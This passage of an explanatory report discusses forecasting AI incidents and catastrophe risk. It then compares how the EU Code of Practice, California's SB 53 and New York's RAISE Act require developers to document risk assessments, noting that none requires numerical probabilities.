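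Forecasting precursors well also doesn't prove that someone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. That estimate depends on the share of incidents that would turn into disasters, which may be as uncertain as the probability of the catastrophe. The shuttle's managers could have forecast seal erosion correctly and still have been wrong about how often an eroded seal would burn through. But when small incidents repeatedly surprise a group, there is good reason to doubt its estimates of large ones.

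No major AI developer appears to have published a numerical forecast of its own incidents. Developers publish counts and rates afterwards, which is how readers know about the break-ins. Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 came fairly close to a forecast because it had a three-month limit, but it covered the model's ability rather than incidents.

A panel of outside forecasters went further in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, estimating the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. The panel also forecast smaller events, including financial losses from cybercrime and whether a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Some questions were conditional on how fast AI progresses, which helps separate disagreement about that pace from disagreement about AI's dangers. Readers will eventually be able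 to compare the cybercrime forecasts with actual losses and decide how much weight to give the panel's other forecasts. However, panel members don't have access to a developer's internal records, so they are less well placed than the company's own staff to predict what its models will do.

### What the rules require in writing

Governments have begun to require written risk assessments from AI developers, but none of the main rules requires a probability expressed as a number.

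The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to putting numbers on AI risk. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it voluntarily to help show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that they can use numbers, words or a mixture. "Unlikely" and "severe" would therefore be enough, though two separate estimates are more informative than a single overall rating.

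The code also requires developers to define in advance what risk they will accept, using measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. Levels like OpenAI's High and Critical fit this rule. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on its risk assessment, according to BCLP. The report must justify accepting the risk, explain the safety margin and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Developers must also keep track of key decisions, and keep records of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. An official could use this material to check much of what a company accepted and why. The public will see less, because the full report goes to the AI Office.

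California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin (2025). The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it puts no number on likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

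*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says SB 53 requires developers to set measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards. This overstates the law, which requires developers to explain how they define and assess their thresholds but lets them do so in words. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to CalMatters. The record-keeping rule only requires a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published document to keep the full text for five years, so it does not preserve an assessor's estimate that was never in the text.

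New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally went further. Developers would have had to keep documentation of their safety protocols for five years and show unredacted versions to state officials, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An independent auditor would have checked the protocols every year, and the developer would have had to keep the audit report while the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

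The legislature repealed that text in 2026 and replaced it with one closer to California's. The section headings in the new version, published by the New York State Senate, cover transparency, reporting and disclosure, but not audits. According to Davis Polk, both states now require frameworks that explain how a developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk. In New York, as in California, the developer can explain this in words alone. New York's record-keeping requirement is likely to be closer to California's narrow rule than to the original five-year duty. Under all three sets of rules, a company whose assessors put the same risk at 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000 can file the word they agreed on and omit both numbers.
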